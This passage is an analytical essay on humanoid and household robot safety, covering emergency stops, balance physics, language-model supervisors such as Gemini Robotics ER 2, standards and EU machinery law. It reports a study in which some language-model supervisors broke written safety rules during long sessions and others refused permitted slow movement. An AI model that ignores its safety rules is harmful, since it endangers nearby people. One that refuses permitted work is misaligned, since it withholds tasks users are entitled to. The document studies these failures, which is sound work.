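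*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) instead gives the policy itself sensors that detect nearby people and objects, so that it can avoid them while it works. According to the paper, researchers evaluated earlier policies on task success and assumed that the workspace held only the objects in the demonstrations. A person's hand reaching into the workspace breaks that assumption, even if nothing else in the kitchen is new.

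Force caps limit how hard a robot pushes, but the harm also depends on what it pushes and with what. A force of 50 newtons spread over a square centimetre, about the size of a fingertip, gives a pressure of 0.5 megapascals. If the robot is holding a knife and the same force acts on a square millimetre of blade, the pressure is a hundred times higher, at 50 megapascals. Some dangerous actions, such as turning on a stove, take so little force that a cap low enough to prevent them would also prevent most useful work. When the simulated Gemini Robotics policy closed a laptop with scissors inside, the danger came from the action it chose, not its speed.

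*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tests a filter on a G1 that a person steers through a virtual-reality headset towards one of two neighbouring switches. Operating the wrong switch may take the same force as operating the right one, so to prevent a wrong choice the filter uses the intended target as well as images from a depth camera. To stop the robot that picked up the pot instead of the water bottle, a filter would have needed its own correct interpretation of "Pour water into the pot", because the policy lacked one.

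### When stopping is dangerous

Emergency stops suit machines that are harmless when still. A robot arm that stops while holding a pan of hot oil above a child remains dangerous, especially if the gripper opens. To move the pan away, the control system needs information about what the robot is holding and which path is clear, which a simple stop signal does not provide.

A humanoid has the same problem with its own body. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and has moved a distance $x_0$ past the edge of its feet, and the motors no longer correct its balance, then the distance grows at first as

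$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For $h = 0.7$ metres, a 2 cm error becomes 20 cm in 0.8 seconds. Cutting the power in the middle of a step can therefore drop the whole robot on the person whom the stop was meant to protect.

Agility uses a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The stop therefore depends on working balance software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same dependence in an attempt to build a certifiable work area for a G1. A light curtain monitors the open side, but the safety controller sends the stop as a message instead of cutting the power through a relay. Balance software reportedly caused the H1 to thrash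 about, and only a full power cut stopped it. An engineer therefore has to choose between a stop that may make the robot fall and one that relies on software that may have failed.

Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, can stop, move out of the way or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible resting state because the robot has less far to fall, but it needs time and clear floor to sit down.

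Eide and Holt propose a longer procedure for when something goes wrong. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits. An engineer could program a known place to put the object down in a fixed work area, but in a new home the robot has to find one. If the unfamiliar scene caused the failure, a recovery that relies on the same policy may fail too.

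### A reasoning model as supervisor

Google DeepMind uses a second model to judge what a speed limit can't. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, plans a task and hands the movements to a vision-language-action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software company's blog, gives the values from Google DeepMind's safety charts:

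| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Human proximity at 1 metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

The improvement over ER 1.6 took only about three months. ER 1.6 did worse than both general-purpose models, so specialising a model for robotics had not made it safer. A score of 93% still means 7 errors in every 100 test cases. A common requirement for a robot's safety functions, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The two measure different things, since the first counts mistakes about images and the second mainly covers faults in the control system, but a model with this score couldn't be the only thing protecting a person.

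The supervisor may also react too slowly. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. Increasing the reaction time in the separation formula from 0.1 seconds to 1 second raises the required distance from 0.89 to 3.23 metres, not counting the model's computing time. Detecting someone at 1 metre would then be too late in the worst case.

Google DeepMind does not present Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a substitute for certified protection. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written before ER 2, describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A customer who used ER 2 to direct a strong robot near people would very likely come close to a prohibited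 use.

The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for such supervisors. According to Parada, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is more relevant to unfamiliar settings than a proximity test, because it tests whether a model recognises that it should not proceed. The launch announcements don't include ASIMOV-Agentic scores, but Utomo says they are in a separate technical report.

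Eide and Holt quote a result from the earlier ASIMOV-2.0, in which every leading model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a particular robot's limits with physics and images. Those models are from 2025, and newer scores for following safety instructions suggest considerable progress since then, though the tests may not be comparable. Eide and Holt use the older figure to argue for outside certification, and their company promotes its own certification scheme.

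Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested whether language models follow even simple rules over a long session. Each model acted as the supervisor of a humanoid robot and received 100 commands, along with five written safety rules. One rule limited the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within 1 metre, and another required it to stop when a person was closer than half a metre. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 violations in a session.

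The researchers then shortened the record of earlier commands given to the models but left the rules unchanged. The average number of behavioural problems fell by 42% to 57% in all three models, but GPT-4o-mini's full violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A change made to cut computing costs can therefore make a supervisor less safe even when other measures improve. These were small, older models in a text-only test, so the counts don't apply to ER 2. The test also covered excessive caution, such as refusing all movement when the rules allowed slow movement. Only Gemini consistently slowed the robot to the permitted speed instead.

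### Standards and law

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, mostly does not require anyone to predict what a policy will do. Its protective measures include separation monitoring, monitored stops and software limits on where the robot can move. Bajrami and colleagues based their five rules on measures of this kind. An assessor can check such measures without knowing which movement the policy will produce, so they suit behaviour that nobody can list in advance.

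But the assessment behind those limits still starts from an intended task. An integrator who approves a robot for moving boxes may not have considered what happens when someone leaves a knife among them. Eide and Holt argue that the ISO standards cover collision forces and emergency stops but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority or when to refuse. This criticism seems fair for homes and hospitals, but in a fenced factory area, physical limits may be enough to protect people, even if the robot sometimes ruins the product.

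Two-legged robots have lacked a safety standard of their own. A committee is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance, and Stacker reports that Agility is leading the work. A balance standard would address falls and safe stops, but would not by itself cover whether an upright robot picks up the right object. Agility's Jonathan Hurst says insurers need a way to understand the risk they underwrite. He expects household humanoids to be more than ten years away, although Eide and Holt report that 1X is already shipping one.

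*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research concerned physical safety, and far less dealt with standards.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses changing behaviour more directly. For machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from changes that are foreseeable and intended when the product goes on sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.

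A robot's movement space is easy to define and enforce, but a robot foundation model's task is much harder to define. If a manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", the rule excludes very little. If the task is "folding shirts", a user who talks the robot through loading an air fryer is using it outside the defined task. The requirement to cover foreseeable changes also helps little with abilities that surprise the developers, as π0.7's ability to load an air fryer did.

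The regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour when they perform a safety function. A supervisor might fall under this rule if the manufacturer relies on it to protect people by stopping the robot. A policy that only moves the arm within limits set by a conventional safety controller probably would not, even though its actions make those limits necessary. Lawyers could also dispute whether a network is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after the sale.

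To handle unlisted behaviour, Eide and Holt propose that each authorisation cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot that worked safely in a hospital would need new evidence before working in a private home. This fits the evidence that a policy's performance varies greatly between settings. Their example for a robot that works mostly on its own in an institution requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. But 400 hours is too short to measure rare injuries. By the $3/n$ rule, a robot that hurt nobody in that time could still injure someone as often as once every 133 hours.

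### Separate guardrails, trained caution or better generalisation

Bajrami and colleagues favour using programmed monitors to enforce rules with clear thresholds, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre, and language models to handle rules that depend on meaning, such as not handing over a tool blade-first. Engineers can test a separate monitor once and keep it when the policy changes. Its rules also still apply if someone deliberately prompts the robot to cause harm.

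*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes guardrails that simply block commands because they end the task and work poorly when the instruction is harmless but a danger develops along the way. For example, a child might reach for the kettle while the robot is making tea. The paper proposes giving the robot skills for removing such hazards and then finishing the task. That would deal with the hot pan better than stopping would, but it also gives the robot more actions that could go wrong in an unfamiliar room.

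Training caution into the model addresses the same weakness. Developers have trained models to reason explicitly about a particular robot's limits before acting, which has raised the models' scores on tests of following constraints. Such a model could recognise a knife or a child, which a distance sensor treats like any other object. But its caution is learned, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as its other skills. A separate monitor with its own sensors gives some protection against this, but two learned models that use the same camera images may make the same mistake.

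Some field reports support the more optimistic view that better generalisation will reduce accidents. Ultra reports that π0.6 recovers more intelligently in rare situations than its predecessors and can use more strategies. A robot that fumbles less should drop fewer things and need rescuing less often, which is probably the strongest safety argument for more capable policies. Weave's 50% fall in interventions is weaker support, because it came from adding Weave's own recordings to the pretraining data. That made Weave's laundry more familiar to the model, but doesn't show that the model handles unfamiliar work better.

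People also use robots differently as models improve. A company may remove barriers, assign fewer staff or give the robots harder tasks. If a new model halves accidents per hour but robots work ten times as many hours, total accidents will rise fivefold. Companies could test the optimistic view that better models make robots safer by publishing injuries and near misses per hour, with separate figures for new sites and for tasks missing from the training data.
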